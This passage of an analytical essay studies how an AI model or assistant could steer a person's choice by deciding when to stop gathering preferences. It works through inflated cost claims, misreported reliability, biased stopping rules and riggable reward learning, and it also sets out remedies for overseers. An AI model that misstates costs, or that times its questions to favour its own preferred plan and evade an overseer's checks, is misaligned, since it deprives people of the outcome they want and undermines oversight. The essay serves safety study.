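More modest exaggerations also satisfy the theorem. The proof requires only that each evaluation's expected improvement is at least its true cost. An agent that overstates costs requires a larger expected improvement before it asks, so its regret stays within the bound even when an overseer recalculates it with the true costs. This holds even if the agent exaggerates some options' costs more than others, or changes its claims partway through. Vu and colleagues call the guarantee "a different kind of statement from Bellman optimality".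 A proof of Bellman optimality would use the recursion for optimal stopping to show that no other policy does better, and only that stronger proof would rule out stopping too soon.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent's probabilities are right. On one dataset where the agent had to estimate the costs as it went, stopping immediately had a lower average regret than following the rule. The theorem rules out that result when the probabilities are right.

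### Inflating the cost of a rating

Suppose the assistant prefers the flat that the person has rated 0.6. One other flat remains, which is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and the true cost of a rating is 0.1.

| | True cost | Claimed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of asking | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reservation value (1 − 2c) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Best rating in hand | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decision | Ask | Stop |

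Half the time, asking would give the person a flat rated 1, and otherwise they would keep the one rated 0.6. That averages 0.7 after the true cost, so the false claim, which leaves them with 0.6, loses them 0.1 on average. A claimed cost of 0.2 would have been enough, because the reservation value would then equal the rating in hand and the rule stops on a tie. The exaggeration needed is smaller when the favoured flat has a higher rating. If it were rated 0.7, a claim of 0.15 would be enough.

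The loss grows with the number of options the person never gets to rate. With ten such flats remaining, the honest rule would give the person about 0.80 after costs, but the same claim of 0.2 still stops the search at 0.6, so the loss doubles to 0.2. An assistant that chooses only among rated flats can also prevent one flat from being chosen by exaggerating only the cost of asking about that flat, like the robot that avoided questions about speed.

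The assistant may not need to change its middle estimate of the cost. When costs are unknown, Xie and colleagues use their expected value, which rises with uncertainty because a cost can turn out far higher than the estimate but not below zero. In their model, a middle estimate of 0.1 that is typically off by a factor of 3.3 in either direction has an expected value of about 0.205. An assistant that claimed to be this unsure how much effort a rating takes would stop at 0.6, and an overseer who checked only the middle estimate would find nothing wrong.

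Their method for meeting a budget can also be gamed. To keep the expected cost within a budget B, it sets the exchange rate at λ = U/(B − C), where U is the expected gap between the first option and the best. Doubling the claimed value of U doubles λ, and so doubles the cost assigned to every question. The agent therefore stops sooner, even though a larger U implies that much better options exist. If the overseer sets U at the full range of the ratings, the agent can't inflate it, but the search may use much less than its budget.

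Economists have studied what happens when a searcher hands the search to someone with different interests. Beyhaghi and Cai describe mechanisms that keep the loss small when each option is either suitable or unsuitable. With a wider range of values, no mechanism can guarantee a fixed fraction of what the searcher could have achieved alone. *Delegated Pandora's Box* (Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel, 2022) studies a partial remedy in which the two sides share the costs. For example, an employer might pay most of the cost of interviewing promising candidates, while the recruitment agency pays most of the cost for the others. This is hard to copy when the search uses the person's own attention, which the assistant can't supply for them. *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the user's own preferences to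 estimate how they trade cost against performance. An assistant that chose the questions for that estimate could still influence it.

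## Influence through the choice of when to stop gathering honest evidence

The assistant that wanted to keep the flat rated 0.6 had to misstate the cost of a rating to end the search. An agent that decides when to stop asking can influence the result without misstating anything, by stopping only when genuine answers favour the outcome it prefers. In *A Theory of Influence* (2005), published in 2007 as *Influence through ignorance*, Brocas and Carrillo calculated how much this control is worth to the party that has it. The limit on the agent's influence depends on the prior and on how strong the evidence must be for the agent to get the outcome it prefers.

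### A chair who decides when to vote

In Brocas and Carrillo's model, a leader can collect as much free evidence as he likes, and a decision-maker acts once he stops. Both see all the evidence and interpret it the same way, so the leader has no private information. Their examples include the chair of a hiring committee, who can ask for another reference letter or call a vote, and a newspaper that decides whether to keep a reporter in a foreign country. *Too much information?* (2008), a news article about the research, gives the example of a drug company that has to publish all its findings. If early trials show no short-term side effects, the company may release the drug without running follow-up trials.

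Suppose the hiring committee has three options: hire the candidate, offer a trial period or reject the application. A trial is worth 1 to the committee whether or not the candidate is good. Hiring is worth 1/α if the candidate is good and nothing otherwise, so the committee hires once the probability that the candidate is good reaches α. Rejecting is worth 1/β if the candidate is bad and nothing otherwise, so the committee rejects if that probability is below 1 − β. The chair wants to hire the candidate regardless of quality. Hiring is worth x to him, a trial is worth less, y, and a rejection is worth nothing.

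The chair calls the vote as soon as the probability reaches α, because more evidence could only hurt his case. If the probability falls to 1 − β, he can accept a trial or gamble on gathering more evidence, which will end in either a hire or a rejection. Brocas and Carrillo prove that he should accept the trial if y/x is greater than (1 − β)/α and keep gathering evidence otherwise.

The table applies their formulas to a prior of 0.5, an upper cutoff (α) of 0.8 and a lower cutoff (1 − β) of 0.4. Hiring is worth 1 to the chair.

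| Who decides when to stop | Value to the chair | Value to the committee |
|---|---|---|
| The committee | 0.50 | 1.46 |
| The chair, if a trial is worth 0.3 to him | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| The chair, if a trial is worth 0.6 to him | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Since evidence is free, the committee would keep gathering it until practically certain if it controlled when to stop. The chair's rent, which is what he gains by controlling that decision instead, is 0.125 or 0.20 here. In the last row, the committee does no better than if it had offered a trial without looking at any evidence.

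Knowing exactly what the chair is doing doesn't help the committee. It has seen all the evidence he has, so his decision to stop reveals nothing more about the candidate. If he were withholding evidence, the committee could infer that it was unfavourable. Brocas and Carrillo also consider a chair who collects evidence privately and then decides what to show. If the committee knows his preferences and can verify what he shows, it assumes the worst about anything he leaves out. He then gains nothing by hiding evidence, but he earns the same rent as before by choosing when to stop collecting it.

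### Why timing can't change the average posterior

Under Bayes' rule, the possible posteriors after the next answer, weighted by their probabilities, always average to the current one. When the careful plan (A) leads by one answer, its posterior is 0.80. The next answer will move it to 0.941 or 0.50, and the weighted average of these is 0.80. If the assistant could expect the next answer to raise the probability on average, it would have a reason to raise the probability now. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

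Each later question also has an expected effect of zero on the posterior, and a stopping rule can use only the answers so far. The final posterior therefore equals the prior on average, whatever stopping rule the assistant follows. This is the optional stopping theorem, which applies here because a probability always stays between 0 and 1. In the terms of reward-learning theory, timing alone doesn't make learning riggable, because it can't shift what the agent expects to learn.

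This limits how often the assistant can reach a favourable posterior. Let p be the prior probability that the person wants the quick plan (B), and let f be the chance that the assistant ends with a posterior of q or higher for B. Those cases contribute at least f × q to the average posterior, and the others can't contribute less than zero. Since the average is p,

f ≤ p / q

If the assistant starts at even odds between A and B, no stopping rule can bring it to a posterior of 0.8 or higher for B more than 62.5 percent of the time. A rule reaches that limit only if it stops at exactly 0.8 when it succeeds and otherwise continues until the assistant is certain that the person wants A.

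An agent that stops at either an upper posterior H or a lower posterior L must satisfy f × H + (1 − f) × L = p, which gives

f = (p − L) / (H − L)

Brocas and Carrillo derive this formula by a longer route and use it to calculate the chair's rent. If the chair never settles for a trial, a good candidate always gets the job. The chance that a bad candidate also gets it is

P(hire | bad) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − α)/α

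With a prior of 0.5, the committee hires a quarter of the bad candidates if the cutoff is 0.8 and half of them if it is two-thirds.

Neither formula depends on how accurate each piece of evidence is. More accurate evidence moves the posterior further each time, so the chair reaches one of the cutoffs sooner, but his chance of reaching the upper one first stays the same. This result is exact only if the posterior can land precisely on a cutoff. Brocas and Carrillo assume it can, which is a good approximation when each piece of evidence is weak.

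### Stopping when the quick plan leads

Suppose the assistant prefers the quick plan (B) but may carry out only a plan that the answers support. Without that condition, it could choose B every time without asking anything. The prior is even, and each answer is right 80 percent of the time. The assistant asks until B leads by one answer, which gives B a posterior of 0.80.

If the person wants B, B always takes the lead eventually, after 1.67 questions on average. If the person wants A, B takes the lead with probability 0.25. The assistant therefore chooses B with probability 0.625, the highest the formula allows. If B never takes the lead, the assistant would never stop asking, so the table also shows two practical versions of the rule.

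| Stopping rule | Chooses B | Chooses B when the person wants A | Accuracy | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 50.0% | 20.0% | 0.800 | 1 |
| Majority of three | 50.0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 2.32 |
| Lead of two for either plan | 50.0% | 5.9% | 0.941 | 2.94 |
| Stop once B leads, at most three questions | 58.0% | 23.2% | 0.848 | 1.66 |
| Stop once B leads or A leads by three | 61.8% | 24.7% | 0.871 | 2.47 |
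| Stop once B leads, no limit | 62.5% | 25.0% | 0.875 | No finite average |

(The averages for the two rules with a maximum of three questions assume that the assistant skips the third question when it can't change the choice.)

The assistant needs few questions to gain most of its influence. The largest possible increase in the chance of B is 12.5 percentage points. The assistant can achieve an increase of 8 points with a limit of three questions and 10.6 points with a limit of five.

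All three biased rules are more accurate than asking a single question, so their overall accuracy might not look suspicious. The harm is easier to see by comparing people who want different plans. If each question costs 0.05, replacing the majority of three with the biased three-question rule leaves a person who wants A worse off by 0.110 on average. A person who wants B gains 0.080, because the assistant reaches B more often and with fewer questions. The average loss across both groups is only 0.015, so an overseer would learn more from which plan the shortest conversations favour than from average satisfaction.

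The assistant has less influence if it needs stronger evidence for B. If it needs a lead of two, it can choose B at most 53.1 percent of the time, and at most 6.25 percent of the people who want A get B, down from 25 percent. A prior that favours B gives the assistant more influence. With a prior of 0.7 and a required posterior of 0.8, it can choose B up to 87.5 percent of the time, and up to 58 percent of the people who want A could get B.

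The assistant's influence also depends on whether the requirement refers to a lead or to a posterior. If B only has to lead, the assistant can gain influence by asking vaguer questions. If the answers are right only 60 percent of the time, a lead of one gives B a posterior of only 0.60, and an assistant with no limit on questions can choose B 83 percent of the time. Two-thirds of the people who want A would get B. If the requirement is a posterior of at least 0.80, the vague questions don't help, because the assistant then needs a lead of four. It can choose B 60 percent of the time, slightly less often than with the clearer questions.

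The limit holds only for correct posteriors. An assistant that overstates the reliability of answers by claiming it is 95 percent can report a posterior of 0.95 as soon as B leads by one answer. If that posterior were correct, the assistant could choose B at most 52.6 percent of the time, but it can actually do so 62.5 percent of the time. An agent that can choose when to stop is therefore more dangerous if it can also misreport the choice model.

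### Reducing the value of control

The chair's influence depends on the committee changing its decision at a cutoff. Brocas and Carrillo point out that if the chance of hiring rose in proportion to the posterior, controlling the discussion would gain him nothing, since he can't change the average posterior. An overseer could apply this to the assistant by having it choose B with probability equal to B's posterior. Starting from even odds, the assistant would then choose B half the time, however it timed its questions. But it would sometimes choose the less likely plan, so at a lead of two it would be right 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 94.1 percent if it chose the leading plan.

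A less wasteful remedy is to let the decision-maker investigate for herself. In another version of Brocas and Carrillo's model, she can pay to learn the truth after the leader stops. Suppose the upper cutoff is 0.8, the lower one is 0.2 and learning the truth costs her 0.1. If the leader stopped at 0.8, she would pay to learn the truth, so he has to continue until the probability is 0.92. His chance of success falls from 62.5 to 54.3 percent overall, and from 25 to 8.7 percent when the truth is against him. She never pays. In this example, the option makes no difference if it costs her more than 0.25, because the leader knows she won't use it.

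In the assistant's case, this suggests giving the person or the overseer a way to ask further questions that they would find easy enough to use. If reopening the questions takes a long review, the assistant can ignore the possibility that they will do so.

Brocas and Carrillo also suggest, without proving it, that the leader's rent may shrink or disappear if several leaders with opposing interests provide evidence. The party that is behind always has a reason to ask for more evidence if it is free, but if it is costly, the party with less to spend may have to give up.

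In *Information gatekeepers* (2011), Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey ran a laboratory experiment in which two adversaries could each pay for public evidence to influence a decision-maker. The theory predicts that when evidence becomes more expensive for one adversary, that adversary collects less and the other collects more. The participants behaved as predicted.

Measured against the theory, participants made mistakes 15 percent of the time. The error rate was 39 percent for collecting too much evidence and 8 percent for collecting too little. The first rate presumably covers only situations where the theory called for stopping, and the second only those where it called for continuing, since 39 percent of all decisions can't be mistakes if the overall rate is 15 percent. Participants reduced their sampling gradually around the predicted stopping point instead of stopping abruptly, and there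 was little evidence that they learned over 40 matches.

The results suggest that people understand fairly well when more evidence will help their side. But every match had two adversaries, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a person gains when they alone control the evidence. Someone who often gathers evidence for too long would probably gain less than the theory predicts, because the extra evidence can undo a favourable result. A trained agent might not make this mistake.

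### Who should control stopping when evidence is costly

If evidence is free, the committee is better off deciding for itself when to stop. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) examine what changes when evidence is costly. In their model, an informer, such as a drug company, pays for research to persuade an evaluator, such as a regulator, to approve a product. All the results are public. The informer gains the same from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both prefer benefits sooner rather than later.

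Henry and Ottaviani's benchmark is a statistician who uses Wald's sequential method, controls both the research and the decision, and counts the benefits and costs to both sides. They compare this benchmark with three ways of dividing control and link each to a period in US drug regulation.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can do | Evidence needed for approval | When the informer gives up | Period |
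|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer authority | Accept or refuse a single request | Least | Latest | Early twentieth century |
| No commitment | Hold out for more research | Most | Earliest | After a 1938 law |
| Evaluator commitment | Fix a standard in advance | In between | In between | After a 1962 law |

Under informer authority, the company applies as soon as the evidence makes approval barely worthwhile for the regulator. A regulator that can hold out for more evidence does so, because it doesn't pay for the research. The company expects this and gives up sooner when results are poor. If the regulator commits in advance to a more lenient standard, it encourages the company to continue, and both are better off than with no commitment.

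If research were free and delay didn't matter, evaluator commitment would be ideal, because the regulator could insist on near certainty. Under informer authority, the company would get every good product approved, but also too many bad ones. Costs largely reverse this ranking. The company gives up too early under all three arrangements, but the problem is smallest under informer authority. The regulator also ignores the company's benefit from approval, so its standard can be too strict for society. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that informer authority is socially optimal when research is costly enough.

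In a simple example, a product has an even chance of being good, and each test is right 80 percent of the time. Approval is worth 1 to the company, and each test costs it 0.3. The regulator gains 1 by approving a good product and loses 4 by approving a bad one, so it approves only if the probability that the product is good is at least 0.8.

With informer authority, the company runs one test and applies if the result is favourable, for an expected profit of 0.2. If the regulator can instead insist on a second favourable result, the company's chance of getting two in a row is 0.34, and trying would cost it 0.45 on average. The company therefore never starts testing, and nobody benefits even if the product is good.

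If tests were free, the stricter standard would be better. The company would continue after poor results under either standard. The total expected value to both sides would be 0.625 if the regulator approved at a probability of 0.8, and 0.906 if it required two more favourable results than unfavourable ones, which raises the probability to 0.941.

In the costly case, however, the whole gain of 0.2 goes to the company, because the regulator approves at the point where its own expected gain is zero. The argument for informer authority therefore depends on counting the informer's benefit. This makes it a weak argument for letting a biased assistant decide when to stop, because an overseer has little reason to count the assistant's preference for the quick plan as a benefit. An assistant with that authority could also keep asking questions until B was ahead, while the person bore the cost.

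The warning about strict standards still applies if training penalises the assistant for each question, because the assistant may then give up early when the standard is too demanding. Its designers could reduce the penalty or accept weaker evidence, but accepting weaker evidence would give a biased assistant more influence.

### Standards that change with the evidence

Henry and Ottaviani's regulator commits to a standard that stays the same whatever the research finds. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, proves that a regulator can do better by adjusting the standard when the company is free to quit. The standard stays at its initial level until the evidence is so poor that the company is about to quit. The regulator then lowers it just enough to keep the company going, and lowers it further at each new low in the evidence, until it lets the company quit. If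 the results improve, the standard stays where it is.

The regulator only has to remember the current evidence and its lowest point so far. But products approved after long research have often met a lower standard, so more of them turn out to be bad. In the two-plan example, an overseer might normally require a lead of two for B but accept a lead of one if A had been well ahead earlier. In those cases, the chance that B was the wrong choice would rise from 6 to 20 percent. The lower standard might be worthwhile for an assistant that would otherwise stop too soon, but it would only make B easier to reach for an assistant that prefers B and would keep asking anyway.

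McClellan also considers a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The regulator wants to approve promising products sooner, but if it offered a lower standard to optimistic companies, every company would claim to be optimistic. It can instead offer a fast track, which starts with a low standard but ends if the evidence falls to a set level. The company may then continue its research under a stricter standard. A company that exaggerated its optimism is more likely to lose the fast track, so the regulator can set terms that make honesty the better choice.

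An overseer could apply a similar rule to an assistant that claims to be, say, 95 percent sure the person wants B. The assistant could act after one answer favouring B, but would need a lead of three answers for B if the first favoured A. If the claim is honest, the first answer favours A 23 percent of the time. If the assistant actually thinks the odds are even, it expects this 50 percent of the time. Whether the risk deters exaggeration depends on how much harder the stricter rule makes it to reach B, and on what an honest assistant would get without the fast track.

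### Private evidence and a promise made in advance

The committee and the regulator see every result as it comes in, but the sender in Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues' *Persuading while Learning* (2024) learns about a product privately. She commits in advance to a policy for revealing what she learns to a buyer, who adopts the product if the probability that it is good reaches a cutoff. *Persuading while Learning* shows that any such policy amounts to a rule for when to recommend adoption, so the sender also has to choose when to stop. The buyer follows the recommendation if the probability that the product is good, averaged over all the cases that lead to a recommendation at that time, reaches the cutoff. The sender can therefore recommend the product in some cases where the evidence is too weak by itself, as long as stronger cases bring the average up to the cutoff.

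In one example, the product has an even chance of being good, and the buyer adopts it only if the probability that it is good is at least 0.72. The sender gets two signals, one after the other. The first is right 75 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. If the signals were public and the buyer could adopt after either one, the sender would stop after a favourable first signal, and the buyer would adopt half the time. With private signals, the sender can also recommend adoption in a small share of cases where the first signal is unfavourable, which raises the adoption rate to 53 percent. If she waits silently for both signals, she can raise the rate to 64 percent.

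No policy can succeed more than 69 percent of the time, which is the prior divided by the cutoff (0.5/0.72). Private evidence brings the sender closer to this limit but can't take her past it, because the average posterior must still equal the prior.

Waiting is worthwhile only for a patient sender. In the example, she stays silent at first if adoption in the second period is worth at least 95.5 percent as much to her as adoption in the first. If it is worth less than 61.8 percent as much, she maximizes her chance of persuading the buyer in the first period. Arieli and colleagues prove that, in one standard model of how the sender's beliefs change, a sufficiently impatient sender reveals everything she learns until the buyer adopts.

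Brocas and Carrillo's chair gained nothing by keeping evidence private, because the committee assumed the worst about whatever he left out. The sender here can gain because she commits to her policy before she learns anything, so the buyer knows what each recommendation means on average. An assistant that follows a fixed and known policy is in a similar position if the overseer sees only its final recommendation. Requiring the assistant to show each answer as it arrives would remove the extra influence it gets from privacy, but the assistant could still choose when to stop asking.

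## A reward learner that scores better by not asking

The chair of the hiring committee gains from choosing when to vote because he wants the candidate hired whatever the evidence shows. An agent can also gain from cutting its questions short, even if its only goal is to maximise the reward function it learns from people. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that this can happen when a person's answer sets the reward function instead of revealing it. In one of their experiments, an agent knows that its parents would tell it to become a doctor and avoids asking them, because until it asks, it still gets half credit for earning money as a banker.

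### How an answer can change the score

Developers often have a system learn a reward function first and maximise it afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues study an agent that does both at once. Their running example is a child choosing between two reward functions, R_B for becoming a banker and R_D for becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier career, so the child earns 10 if it ends up with R_B and 1 if R_D. It asks one parent and treats the answer as final.

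A history, h, is the full record of what the agent did and observed. The learning process, ρ, gives each reward function R a probability based on that history. The agent chooses its policy, π, to maximise

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

Here ξ is the agent's prior over environments, which in this example differ only in how the parents would answer. In the second sum, the history determines both how well the agent has done by each reward function and how much that function counts. The agent can therefore raise its score by doing better or by steering towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

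### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function is a fact about the environment that the agent can only discover. Formally, there must be a rule, η, that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

The agent updates its beliefs about which environment it is in, and its beliefs about the reward function change accordingly. If the child knows that its parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one, it learns the same fact from either parent.

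Unriggability is a weaker condition. It requires only that the average reward function,

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the history. If the agent can shift this average, the process is riggable. A child who knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor" can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask.

Suppose the child thinks all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each parent says "banker" half the time, so the average is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent it asks, and the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes R_B certain and asking the father makes R_D certain, so η would have to assign R_B to this world to match the first case and R_D to match the second. In a comment on Armstrong's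 *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests that an uninfluenceable process rules out any effect in individual cases, while an unriggable one only rules out an effect on average.

The follow-up post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that such a balance is fragile. The child's process is unriggable only if the two possible disagreements between the parents are equally likely. Suppose the child finds its mother's diary and now thinks she would say "banker" with probability 0.9, but still thinks its father is equally likely to give either answer. Asking her is then worth 9.1 on average and asking him 5.5, so true information has made the process riggable.

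An agent can manipulate its reward learning even when it can't change the odds of which outcome will be rewarded. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent whose side is decided by a coin toss. It is normally rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, the chance that White's victory will be the rewarded outcome is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still switches, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

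### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues built the parent example into a small simulated grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point, the mother is two squares east, money is one square north, and a stethoscope is one square south. The money is worth 10 under R_B, the stethoscope is worth 1 under R_D, and each move subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, its reward is the average of R_B and R_D.

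The researchers compared the standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent that pursues whatever the mother would say if asked. They trained each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, and counted the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Score it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
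|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say "banker", father "doctor" (riggable) | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" (riggable) | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely (unriggable) | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, on either career with equal chance (uninfluenceable) | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

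In the first case, the agent already knows what its mother would say, but R_B counts in full only after she has said it. So the agent takes four extra moves to ask her and learns nothing. Going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind. They also show that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the best policy accept one.

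In the second case, the agent chooses not to ask. If it visited its father, it would end up with R_D and earn 0.7. If it goes straight to the money, it expects 4.9, which is half of 10, minus a penalty of 0.1 for the move. According to the mother's answer, the money is worth nothing, so the agent just loses 0.1.

In the third case, the agent asks the nearer parent, the father, whose answer predicts the mother's no better than a coin flip. The agent earns 5.2 on average when the parents agree and −0.3 when they disagree. It would have done better to take the money without asking anyone, which earns an average of 4.9 when scored by the mother's answer. An overseer who counted questions would prefer the agent that asked, although its behaviour is worse for the mother, whose wishes are the ones that matter.

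### Why the half-and-half default discourages questions

The agent does not ask because the default ignores what the agent already knows. Armstrong and colleagues call an even split the most obvious default for an agent that has asked nobody. An even split is a sensible starting belief for an agent that has no idea what its parents want, but here it still applies when the agent is certain of their answer.

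This can matter even when the agent isn't certain. The next table is an original calculation for the same grid. It assumes the parents agree and varies the probability that both would say "doctor", comparing the half-and-half default with an agent that weights the two reward functions by its actual beliefs.

| Probability of "doctor" | With the half-and-half default | With actual beliefs |
|---|---|---|
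| Below 0.20 | Asks | Takes the money |
| 0.20 to 0.53 | Asks | Asks |
| 0.53 to 0.98 | Takes the money without asking | Asks |
| Above 0.98 | Takes the money without asking | Takes the stethoscope |

With the default, the agent asks when it expects a favorable answer and stops asking otherwise. At a probability of 0.6, asking would earn 4.3 on average. The agent expects to earn 4.9 by not asking but actually earns 3.9.

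*Learning and manipulating learning*, a companion post to the paper, describes a similar problem with a confidence cutoff. An agent must learn whether people prefer cake or death, and it can consult two guards, one of whom lies. Once it is 99 percent sure which guard is truthful, it must accept that guard's answer. Suppose it is 98 percent sure, expects that guard to say "cake", and would find death much easier to provide. It then does best by asking nothing more, because staying below the cutoff means it never has to commit to cake. An agent that wants to finish early has the opposite incentive, which is to reach the cutoff too soon.

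### When free information can't lower the score

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and finds earlier versions of the idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Let H_i be the possible facts, E_k the possible answers and u_ij the worth of action j if H_i is true. Then

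Σ_k max_j Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij ≥ max_j Σ_k Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij

On the left, the agent hears the answer and picks the best action for it, while on the right it picks one action without hearing the answer. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could ignore the answer and take that same action. The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the answer is.

In the example of the careful and quick plans, the two sides are equal at a lead of one, so the next question has no value by itself but does no harm if asking carries no penalty.

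Ahmed and Salow stress two conditions in *Don't Look Now*. The observation must be free of every cost, including time and missed opportunities, and making it must not affect anything that the success of the agent's actions depends on. Pruss (2026) similarly requires in a blog post that, given what the experiment would show, the expected utility of each choice must not depend on whether anyone has performed the experiment. The gridworld agent violates Pruss's condition when both parents would say "doctor". It scores the money at 4.9 if it hasn't asked and at −0.3 if it has asked its father, and the extra walking accounts for only 0.2 of the difference.

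An uninfluenceable process satisfies the condition because asking about the reward function does not change it. A free question therefore never lowers the agent's expected score. The inequality also holds for unriggable processes, since it only requires the average reward function to stay the same. But if the agent can influence such a process, a higher score may not mean a better result for the person, as with the agent that obeyed its father.

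Ahmed and Salow also give counterexamples that don't involve any influence on the facts. In one, someone glances at an unmarked clock with a single hand that has 60 possible positions, and can read it only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, their evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the glance makes "even" seem more likely when the truth is odd, and the reverse happens when the truth is even. If they can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar if it wins, looking first always leads them to buy the losing bet. Good's proof assumes that the observer learns exactly one of several non-overlapping answers, but the possible answers from a glance at the clock overlap. An agent that misjudges what its evidence is could therefore have an honest reason to avoid a free question.

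The other counterexample concerns attitudes to risk. Many people value a guaranteed prize more than expected-utility theory allows, and some decision theorists consider this reasonable. Such a person may turn down free information before choosing, because it could lead them to change a choice they now think best overall.

### Where a motive to stop early comes from

Under Good's assumptions, an agent whose learning process is uninfluenceable and who has no goal beyond the learned reward can gain from stopping only by saving the cost of a question. In the fourth gridworld case, the agent visits its father because his answer adds 0.5 to its expected reward, while the two extra moves reduce it by 0.2. If each move reduced the reward by more than 0.25, the agent would do better to take the money without asking. Stopping would then be principled, provided the cost of a move was real and mattered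 to the person.

If the learning process is riggable, the agent has another reason not to ask, because it can keep an easier reward function by not hearing the answer. It does this by maximising the score its designers gave it, and it doesn't need a hidden preference or have to misstate anything. The error is in how that score treats an unanswered question.

An agent with a stake outside the learned reward can also stop asking out of self-interest, as the chair of the hiring committee did, but only if the answers limit what the agent may do. An assistant that could carry out the quick plan whatever the person said would lose nothing by listening to every answer. A rule that lets the answers limit the assistant's actions therefore also gives it a motive to stop asking.

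The cost of a question can also fall on the agent instead of the person. Suppose a question costs the person 0.05, but training penalises the assistant by 0.10 for each one. The assistant then scores best by stopping at a lead of one, although the person would be better off if it continued to a lead of two. Stopping early does not bias the choice towards either plan, and the designers could prevent it by setting the penalty equal to the person's cost.

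An agent may fail to ask even when it has none of these incentives. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the task description with the letters "xxxx" and let language models either act or ask for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol took an ordinary action in 81.3 percent of its responses on simulated household tasks, 36.7 percent on science tasks and 94.6 percent in an online shop. These figures measure how often the model acted without a stated goal, and a habit of continuing would explain them as well as a gain from not asking would.

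### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote there an hour ago can't change that reward. If the agent is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. But if it is told to maximise the reward the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it again has no influence. It can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

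The general method uses a fixed default policy, π₀, and asks which reward function the agent would have learned by following it:

P(R | η_π₀, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The right side depends on the environment and the default policy but not on what the agent does. In the gridworld, the agent walks east to the mother under the default policy, so the correct reward function is the one she would name.

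This removes the gain from not asking. When the agent knows that she would say "doctor", it scores itself by R_D whether or not it visits her. It now calculates that taking the money is worth −0.1 instead of 4.9, so it goes to the stethoscope and earns 0.9. It also skips the pointless visit in the first case, because knowing what she would say is enough.

The counterfactual agent still asks when it is uncertain. If all four combinations are equally likely, it visits its mother for an expected reward of 5.0, compared with 4.9 for taking the money without asking. If the penalty per move were more than 0.125 instead of 0.1, the agent would stop asking. But its own calculation would match the reward determined by the mother's answer, so it would be stopping because of the penalty.

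An assistant choosing between the two plans could by default ask five set questions and follow the majority. If it stopped after two, it would have to estimate the other three answers, and couldn't treat them as an even split if it expected them to favour the careful plan. An assistant with an outside stake could still misreport that estimate.

### Limits and objections

The default policy has to ask the right person the right question. The true rewards in the table depend on the researchers' stipulation that the mother's answer was correct. If the default had been to visit the father, the standard agent's behaviour in the third case would have been ideal. The experiments also gave each agent the exact probabilities of the answers, whereas a deployed agent would have to estimate what a person would have said if asked.

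Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers would have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. Even "asking" and "parent" would need precise definitions, and they leave this problem open. They also warn that a learning process that people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. If an overseer can correct the reward function after seeing what the agent does, the agent can influence the correction through its actions. This is a problem for an overseer who wants to reopen the questions after a suspicious stop. They suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

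Their appendix gives another method, which makes a process unriggable by adding correction terms to the reward functions. But in one example, the agent may end up with 1.5 times one reward function minus half of another, so it would gain by doing badly at something people might have wanted.

A long reply published with *Learning and manipulating learning* calls the mathematical route "most likely a dead end". Its author, who supports the general aim, imagines an agent whose fixed reward function measures how much its teacher smiles. The agent can't influence which reward function it has, so its learning process is formally uninfluenceable, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The reply recommends adding constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. If the agent's questions made the teacher frown, it could also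 raise its score by asking fewer of them, and its learning process would still be uninfluenceable.

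## Experimenters who stop when the result suits them

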